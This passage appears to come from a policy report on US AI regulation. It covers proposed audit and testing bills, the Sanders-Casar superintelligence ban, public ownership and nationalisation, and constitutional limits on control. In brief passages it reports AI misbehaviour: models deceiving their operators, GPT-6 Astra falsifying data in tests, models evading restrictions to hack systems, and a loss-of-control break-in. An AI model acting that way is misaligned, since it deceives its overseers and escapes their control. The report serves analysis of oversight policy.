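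The caucus plans to endorse bipartisan bills and to have developers, experts and officials brief members after a serious incident. It can't hold a formal vote on a bill, but it could be useful because it includes the lawmakers who led the drafting of the FRONTIER Act, the American AI Security Act, the SAFE AI Act outline and the AI Kill Switch Act, who will otherwise compete for the same space on the House's calendar. Franklin, Houchin and Lawler, three of the Republicans who have put their names to these bills, are not founding members.

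### What could pass in the next Congress?

Little time remains for the December House vote that Obernolte hoped for, so any audit law will probably have to wait for the new Congress. Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they need 60 votes to end debate on most bills, which means finding four Republicans. Hawley introduced a testing bill, Jerry Moran of Kansas cosponsored Romney's, and Cruz and Thune took part in the talks with Klobuchar, but these four Republicans have never supported the same text.

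For the next two years, a mandatory audit law almost certainly needs Trump's signature, because overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If everyone voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. At least 12 House Republicans have joined the caucus, signed the September letter or backed one of the House measures, and some of those 12 may not return in January. Even if all 12 returned and voted to override, they would be far too few.

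Trahan may not need Obernolte to pass her revision in the House, but she would probably need him, or someone with similar standing, to get it signed. Trump has endorsed Obernolte several times, and Obernolte voted against certifying the 2020 election in his first days in Congress. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) said that if anyone could get such a bill through, he and his colleagues could.

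The FRONTIER Act would create a new Under Secretary, which could be another obstacle. In March the White House published a framework for AI legislation that opposed creating any new federal body to write rules for AI generally (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Supporters could answer that the Under Secretary would work inside an existing department and regulate only the largest developers' most dangerous models.

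The bill most likely to pass is probably a modest one that would require the largest developers to report serious incidents and undergo a yearly audit of whether they had kept their own safety promises. Six companies have promised Trump that they will hire outside auditors or evaluators, so he could present the law as a way to hold them to that promise. In return, Democrats might let the law displace state rules on the same narrow subjects once federal auditors were at work, as AVERI suggested. They could also attach it to the annual defence bill, as members of both parties are trying to do with limits on chip exports, since a president is less likely to veto a bill that funds the armed forces. A compulsory government review before every release is much less likely to pass, unless another accident changes Trump's mind.

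If Congress does nothing, more states may follow Illinois. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, up from 24, and they took full control of six more state governments in November. A company that expects several different state audits has good reason to accept a single federal audit, and Republicans who want a national standard may have to accept it too.

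## How does auditing relate to licensing or owning AI developers?

Even with a mandatory audit, the company that built a model still makes most decisions about it. Some members of Congress want the government to take over some of those decisions by licensing developers, and a few proposals raise the possibility of public ownership. Licensing would depend heavily on something like an audit but public ownership would not, which is one reason to treat ownership as a separate question from safety.

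### Forms of government control

| What the government may do | American example | What an audit adds |
|---|---|---|
| Require disclosure | California's SB 53 | A check on whether the disclosures are true |
| Require an audit | Illinois's SB 315 | The audit is the control |
| Test a model | American AI Security Act | Evidence about the company, which tests of the model cannot give |
| Suspend a model | FRONTIER Act | Early warning, and findings that a court can examine |
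| License a developer or model | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proof that the company meets the conditions and continues to meet them |
| Own part of a company | Sanders's wealth fund bill | Nothing essential |
| Own a whole company | An option for study in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill | An outside check on the government itself |

The table lists the forms from weakest to strongest. The order is approximate because a strict audit can constrain a company more than a licence that officials grant automatically, and because one law can combine several forms.

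Officials can suspend a model without an audit, as the Trump administration did in June 2026, but they need inspections to enforce the conditions of a licence. Suppose Dunmore, the fictional very large developer, receives a licence on condition that its filters block requests for help with biological weapons, then loosens the filter for business customers six months later. Unless somebody inspects the company, the licensing office will not know that the filter has changed. A civil servant or a private auditor could do the inspection, and the work would be much the same.

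A ban on AI models with a certain ability would still require audits, even though officials would have nothing to approve. Somebody would have to find out whether a model has the ability, preferably during training, and that takes at least as much inspection as a licence. A ban on training runs above a certain size would be easier to enforce, since officials could look for large clusters of chips.

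### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, whose 2023 outline would have licensed AI companies, introduced a bill on 29 September 2025 that takes a more gradual approach. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme for testing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department has experience with secret technical work because it runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, published by Hawley's office in 2025, lists national security, civil liberties and labour protections as the programme's subjects.

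The bill has no revenue or spending threshold, so it would cover Larkfield, the invented developer with nothing to sell, and anyone who substantially modified a large enough model. The programme would cover a company once it took steps to start a training run, so the department could ask for its code, data and weights long before a launch.

The bill would require a company to cooperate with testing before deploying a model, but it wouldn't require the model to pass. If testers found that a model deceives its operators, the department would send the company a formal report on the risks and could recommend containment measures, but the company could still release the model. A company that refused to hand over the model's weights and released it anyway would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

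The bill does not define participation or set a time limit for the tests. A Secretary of Energy could therefore argue that a company is not participating until the department has finished testing its model, and the duty to cooperate would then become an open-ended delay. Congress could settle this with one sentence. The bar also does not cover internal deployment, so a company could keep using its model internally however badly the model did in the tests.

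The definition of a loss of control is very broad, and includes a model that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". It would cover the Hugging Face break-in, which the narrower Illinois definition would not, but it would also cover a coding assistant that edited the wrong file. That breadth is reasonable for a programme that collects data, but it would make the definition a poor test for refusing a licence.

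Private auditors would have a small role. The department would arrange independent outside assessments where feasible, but both these and its own standardised tests would be classified. Secrecy makes sense for weapons research, but it is a serious drawback for findings about deception or competition, which customers and other developers could use.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new money and gives the department no formal power to regulate developers, but calls it "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. That growth isn't certain, but the bill does prepare for it by requiring the Secretary to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment and to update it every year. The recommendation would cover standards, certification, licensing, the monitoring of AI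 hardware and the possible need for a new agency.

If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the programme would have to start by 29 September and the first recommendation would be due on 25 June 2028. By then the department would have about nine months of test results, which would probably be enough to describe what goes wrong but not to show which rules prevent it. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

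The bill mentions nationalisation in its list of the programme's duties, which is separate from the section on the report to Congress. The programme would develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage the development of artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people in most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control.

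These words would make nationalisation a subject for official study, but they would not nationalise a company or authorise anyone to do so. The resulting options could well reach Congress, because the report must include options for dealing with imminent dangers. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

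Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want to prohibit the most dangerous AI and license other frontier AI. They announced their bill on 3 September 2026, but Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that they had not released the full text. They introduced it on 23 September, according to their press release, reposted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It became S. 5493 in the Senate. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* wrongly gives 3 September as the introduction date.

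The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar for cognitive performance, covering systems that only matched people across a broad range of tasks.

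A second ban would cover systems that do not qualify as superintelligence but have any of six "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of them, such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Another is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system.

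Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw models already in use. It cites the sponsors' press release, which warned that AI models can get around restrictions to hack computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. The objection is convincing. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra occasionally falsified data, which might count as deceiving humans. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, but a ban on the mere capacity to deceive could cover most capable models. A threshold for how often or how well a model does these things would be more workable and would give auditors something definite to measure.

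The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes advanced AI as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

Under those rules, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. It could also order a company to disconnect or disable a system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A board of experts would advise the department. The sponsors' summary mentions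 no private auditors, so the department would need its own inspectors or the authority to hire some.

The penalties are far heavier than in any other bill on frontier AI. A company could be permanently dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and could forfeit intellectual property and other assets. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. This would give executives a strong reason to commission thorough audits, since a careful outside report would help show that they had not been reckless. It could also make staff afraid to write down a worrying test result that a prosecutor might later read. Protecting people who report problems promptly would reduce that fear. Congress would also have to make sure that an auditor holding a copy of a model for testing did not count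 as illegally possessing it.

A researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind were among the AI company employees supporting the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for confronting the danger but did not endorse the ban and asked for a "more measured approach". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called that day for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Such inspections would be closer to the highest level of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose than to anything in American law.

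The bill has not left committee. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in the new Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks might attract Republicans. That bill would be easier to pass, and it could overlap with the audits of self-improvement in Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. But the original bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A narrower bill would have to specify how much of the research an AI system may do.

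### Public shares and nationalisation

In June 2026 Sanders introduced a separate bill to create a sovereign wealth fund (a public investment fund) paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Supporters of public shareholding often want citizens to share in the profits from a technology that may eliminate many of their jobs. This aim is reasonable, but sharing profits is not a safety measure.

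A government that owned part of an AI developer and had promised the dividends to voters might be less willing to accept a delay caused by an audit than a government that owned nothing. Suppose a public fund owned half of a developer that paid $20 billion a year in dividends. The fund would receive $10 billion a year. If an auditor found a fault that would delay the next model by three months, the fund would lose money along with the other shareholders.

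Government ownership of an AI developer would affect safety only if it came with control, which a stake doesn't always bring. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mainly as a financial interest, without a seat on its board. Two months earlier it had obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which required no large investment but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters.

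A golden share in an AI developer could give the government a veto over releases. The veto would work much like a licence, but it would rest on a private agreement, with no public standard and perhaps no right to a hearing. It would be a poor substitute for a statute, even if the officials using it had good intentions.

Supporters of full nationalisation can make a stronger safety argument. Private companies release models early partly because they fear that a rival will do so first, and a single public owner could end that race. It could also guard model weights as carefully as nuclear secrets. Supporters can also argue that it would be illegitimate for private shareholders to own a system powerful enough to overthrow a government.

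Nationalisation would not end the race with other countries. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and a president who believes that has a reason to push a national project to move faster. State ownership doesn't guarantee caution either. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl reactor, and Sanders has warned of an AI disaster on that scale.

A government agency that owns or promotes an industry has a conflict of interest if it also regulates that industry. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. A nationalised AI developer would need a similar separation. Officials would already have full access to the models, but someone outside the project would still have to check their claims, and secrecy would make that harder than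 auditing a private company. The case for nationalisation is therefore strongest in an emergency in which private developers cannot keep control of their models, and much weaker if the aim is to replace outside scrutiny.

### Do private audits prevent state control or lead to it?

Some people support private audits because they hope to avoid a powerful regulator, while others want audits as a first step towards one. The history of other industries gives some support to both expectations.

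Congress has required public companies to publish independently audited accounts since the 1930s without taking over the companies or approving their products. This shows that an audit requirement can last for decades without leading to state ownership. But Congress tightened public control of the auditors after Enron collapsed, because private oversight had failed.

Drug regulation in the United States moved from review to required approval. In 1937 an untested medicine killed more than 100 Americans. The next year Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could normally go ahead if the Food and Drug Administration did not object within 60 days. This resembles the American AI Security Act, under which a developer could release its model if the NSA missed its deadline. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands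 of babies abroad, Congress required companies to get the agency's approval before selling a new drug.

In both industries, control became stricter after a visible disaster, not simply because officials had collected more information. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is unusual because it would plan the next step in advance. Audits could inform that step, since auditors' records would show which tests find real faults, how long the tests take, and how often companies ignore recommendations. Without that experience, a licensing office would have to guess which conditions to set for a license.

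Audits could also delay stronger rules by letting politicians claim they have already acted. This risk is greatest with compliance audits whose findings nobody has to act on. Congress could reduce it by requiring a public review of the audit system after a few years, with evidence on whether companies fixed the faults auditors found.

### Abuse, capture and delay

Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative commentary, accepts that advanced AI may be dangerous but warns that a cabinet department could politicise decisions about which systems may proceed. It also questions the government's competence, citing losses at the Postal Service and Amtrak. Those losses are weak evidence of how AI inspectors would perform, as the article partly concedes, but the concern about politics is serious. The Trump administration has already used export controls against one developer without publishing its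 reasons.

The Sanders-Casar bill would be especially open to this kind of abuse, because the pause would end only when the department was fully staffed and had written its rules. A president who disliked the AI companies could prolong the pause indefinitely by leaving posts empty, and the Senate could prolong it by refusing to confirm the department's head. A president could also end the pause quickly by appointing compliant officials to write weak rules. A fixed end date, renewable by a vote in Congress, would remove much of that power.

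Private auditing has the advantage of spreading power among more people, but it doesn't remove political influence if the government licenses the auditors. Regulators also face industry pressure, just as paid auditors do. A government department responsible for a handful of developers would depend on them for technical knowledge and might hire many of its staff from them. Regulatory capture is therefore an argument against badly designed systems, whether public or private.

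The clearest drawback of direct control is delay. The Department of Homeland Security opened quickly in 2003 because it absorbed 22 existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have much less to build on, because CAISI is small. Staffing it and writing its rules could easily take two years. During that time, the pause could hold back models that might help with medical research, the kind of progress Casar says he wants.

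Casar acknowledges that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated nuclear limits with the Soviet Union. Reagan's example supports seeking an agreement, but it doesn't show what the United States should do if China refuses. The Trump administration also opposes new AI regulators in principle. In early September, two of its officials hosted a meeting where all G20 members endorsed principles advising against new AI regulators, according to Forkast.

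Leaving the decision to companies also has drawbacks. Casar said that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". According to Common Dreams, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced by 2 December that the company was halting development of its most advanced models for fear of losing control of them. If its rivals continue, Anthropic will be worse off for its caution while the public remains exposed to much the same danger. A rule that binds every developer would solve that problem within the United States.

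The strongest argument for public control is accountability. If Dunmore weighs the risks privately and releases a dangerous model, the people harmed will have had no say in the decision. An auditor's report would give them more information but no say. If a public official approves a release, Congress can at least question that official, and the president can dismiss them. But accountability requires the government to publish its reasons. A secret government approval could leave the public knowing less than a published private audit would.

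Short emergency suspensions would address much of this concern with less burden than licensing every model. Licensing is easier to justify for models that could help someone kill large numbers of people, especially when the developer plans to publish the weights.

### Constitutional limits

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. Congress could therefore nationalise Dunmore, but it would normally have to pay the market price. If the company were worth $1 trillion, that would be 100,000 times CAISI's present annual budget. A president could not nationalise the company alone by declaring an emergency. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without a law from Congress.

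Ordinary taxes do not require compensation, but a tax on AI companies' stock might have to fall on the states in proportion to their populations, as the Constitution requires of any "direct" tax other than an income tax. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court expressly declined to decide whether that rule covers taxes on wealth or holdings. If companies had to hand over shares instead of money, they might also cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which held that making farmers surrender part of their raisin crop was a taking. The government would reply that it was collecting a tax, and the result would depend heavily on how Congress wrote the law.

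A temporary pause is easier to defend. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Judges would consider how long an AI pause lasted and how much it cost the companies, so a pause with no end date would be harder to defend.

Audits and government tests can raise the same issue because they expose trade secrets. The Supreme Court recognised in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that a company's confidential data can be property under the Fifth Amendment. It also held that a company has a weak claim if it submits data knowing how the government may use it. Congress should therefore specify who may see model weights and for what purpose. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the department demand the weights but has no section on protecting trade secrets.

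The First Amendment could limit both licensing and disclosure. A requirement to get permission before publishing is a prior restraint, which courts rarely allow. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court panel held that encryption source code was speech and that the government's export licensing rules for it were unconstitutional, but the court later withdrew the opinion. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code could be speech but let the government restrict what the code did. Under that reasoning, a law aimed at dangerous abilities would be easier to defend than one aimed at the opinions expressed in a model's output.

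If a court treated release as speech, the procedure for restricting it would matter a great deal. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) required film censors to decide quickly, guaranteed prompt access to a judge, and put the burden of going to court on the censor. Anthropic's draft bill would require officials to ask a judge before suspending a model, so it fits that standard better than the open-ended approval process in the Sanders-Casar bill.

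Disclosure laws face a milder version of the problem. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled categories such as hate speech. A developer might argue that having to publish a safety framework similarly forces the company to give opinions on a disputed subject. A duty to report test results and incidents would be legally safer, because it requires facts.

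Due process normally requires notice and a fair hearing before the government takes away something valuable. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the chance of a mistake and the public interest. Courts have often let officials act first in an emergency if a prompt hearing follows, so they would likely uphold a short suspension. The "corporate death penalty" would call for much more protection. Criminal laws must also be clear enough for people to know what is forbidden, and a defendant could argue that nobody can tell when a system begins to "greatly accelerate" research or "could lead to" superintelligence.

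Giving a private auditor a veto over releases would raise a constitutional problem. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court rejected a law that let some coal producers set binding labour terms for others. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it accepted a private body's role in running a federal telephone subsidy because the body remained subordinate to a government agency. A law that let auditors examine a model and recommend against its release would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge if a public official made the binding decision.
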